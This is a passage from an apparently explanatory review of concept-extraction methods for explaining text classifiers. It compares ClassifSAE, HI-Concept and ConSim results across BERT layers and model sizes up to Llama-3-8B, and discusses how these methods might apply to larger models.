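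They explain the lower recovery by saying that early layers have not yet gathered information from the whole text. The prompt format makes this an extreme case because the token before the answer is always a line break. It starts out identical for every news item and only gradually takes in information from the other tokens. In an early layer, most of the model's information about the basketball report must still be in the hidden states of the report's own words, so any method that reads only the last token will miss it.

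Low recovery in an early layer is still somewhat surprising, because later layers can recompute the label from the other tokens. The reconstruction may damage something else that those layers use. ClassifSAE's evaluation sets every feature outside the reserved 20 to zero, and some of those features may, for example, encode what kind of answer the model should give. Reconstructing the hidden state from all the features would test this.

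Zhao and colleagues extracted ten HI-Concept concepts from each of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT on AG News. Recovery accuracy was close to 100% in all four layers. The average impact of a concept was about 0.150 in the three earlier layers and 0.058 in layer 12. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to the method using only the CLS token in layer 12 but every token in the earlier layers, where removing a concept can alter dozens of hidden states instead of one. The difference therefore doesn't show that earlier concepts matter more. Using only the CLS token in all four layers would make the comparison fairer, though the other tokens could then compensate for a removed concept.

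The content of the concepts also changed with depth. In layer 12, most concepts matched one label. In layer 9, one concept combined "government", "internet", "security", "bomb" and "baseball", another was about China, and a third consisted mostly of adjectives such as "low", "big" and "closer". Four measures of how well a concept's keywords fit together generally rose in deeper layers. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the last layer to find errors in a classifier.

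That advice suits someone who wants concepts that are easy to read. But if each concept matches a single label, the explanation can amount to "World, because World". A concept for China that occurs in World, Business and Sci/Tech articles adds information that the label doesn't contain. Earlier layers may therefore be a better place to look for causes that cut across labels, such as the mark of a news agency, provided the method uses all the tokens.

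### ConSim's rankings for three models

ConSim covers a similar range of sizes with different methods. Poché and colleagues tested DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-3-8B. They also tested versions of the two smaller models with an added ReLU, which NMF needs. The table gives each method's rank with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, and methods can share a rank:

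| Classifier | SAE | ICA | NMF | Single neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1 | 1 | – | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT with ReLU | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 with ReLU | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The SAE and ICA were the top two methods for all three unmodified models, although Llama is about 120 times larger than DistilBERT. Adding a ReLU to DistilBERT changed the ranking more than switching to Llama did, moving single neurons from fourth place to first.

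Giving the simulator no explanation ranks third for DistilBERT and T5 but ties for last place for Llama, where even PCA's concepts were better than no explanation. Llama's size could be the cause of this difference, but Poché and colleagues also adapted Llama by prompting alone, whereas they fine-tuned the other two models.

The stable ranking is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to choose a method without testing it on their own model. It doesn't show that the explanations work equally well for all three, because a ranking leaves out the size of the differences between methods. Simulators can also bypass the explanations, as the replication in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed.

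### How far is 8 billion from the models of 2026?

The largest classifier in any of these comparisons is Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024 as the smallest model in a family that goes up to 405 billion parameters. The largest open models now have a trillion parameters or more, over a hundred times as many, though they typically use only a small part of them for each token. The companies behind the strongest commercial models do not publish how large those models are.

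This gap doesn't matter for many developers. A BERT-sized model fine-tuned to sort news or flag offensive posts is well within the tested range, and small classifiers remain attractive because they are fast and cheap to run.

No published comparison tests whether 20 concepts can explain the labels of a model much larger than 8 billion parameters, so there is little evidence for people who use a frontier model as a classifier. SAEs can be trained on far larger models, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4. Gallifant and colleagues got better results from the features of 9B models than from those of a 2B model, but they were building new classifiers rather than explaining existing ones.

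Two obstacles have little to do with the classifier's size. All these methods need its hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't release. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the hidden state just before the label depends on that reasoning as well as on the original text. If the reasoning ends with "so this is a sports story", the concepts in the final hidden state may reflect only that written conclusion. Researchers would have to look for concepts at the points in the reasoning where the model reached the conclusion.
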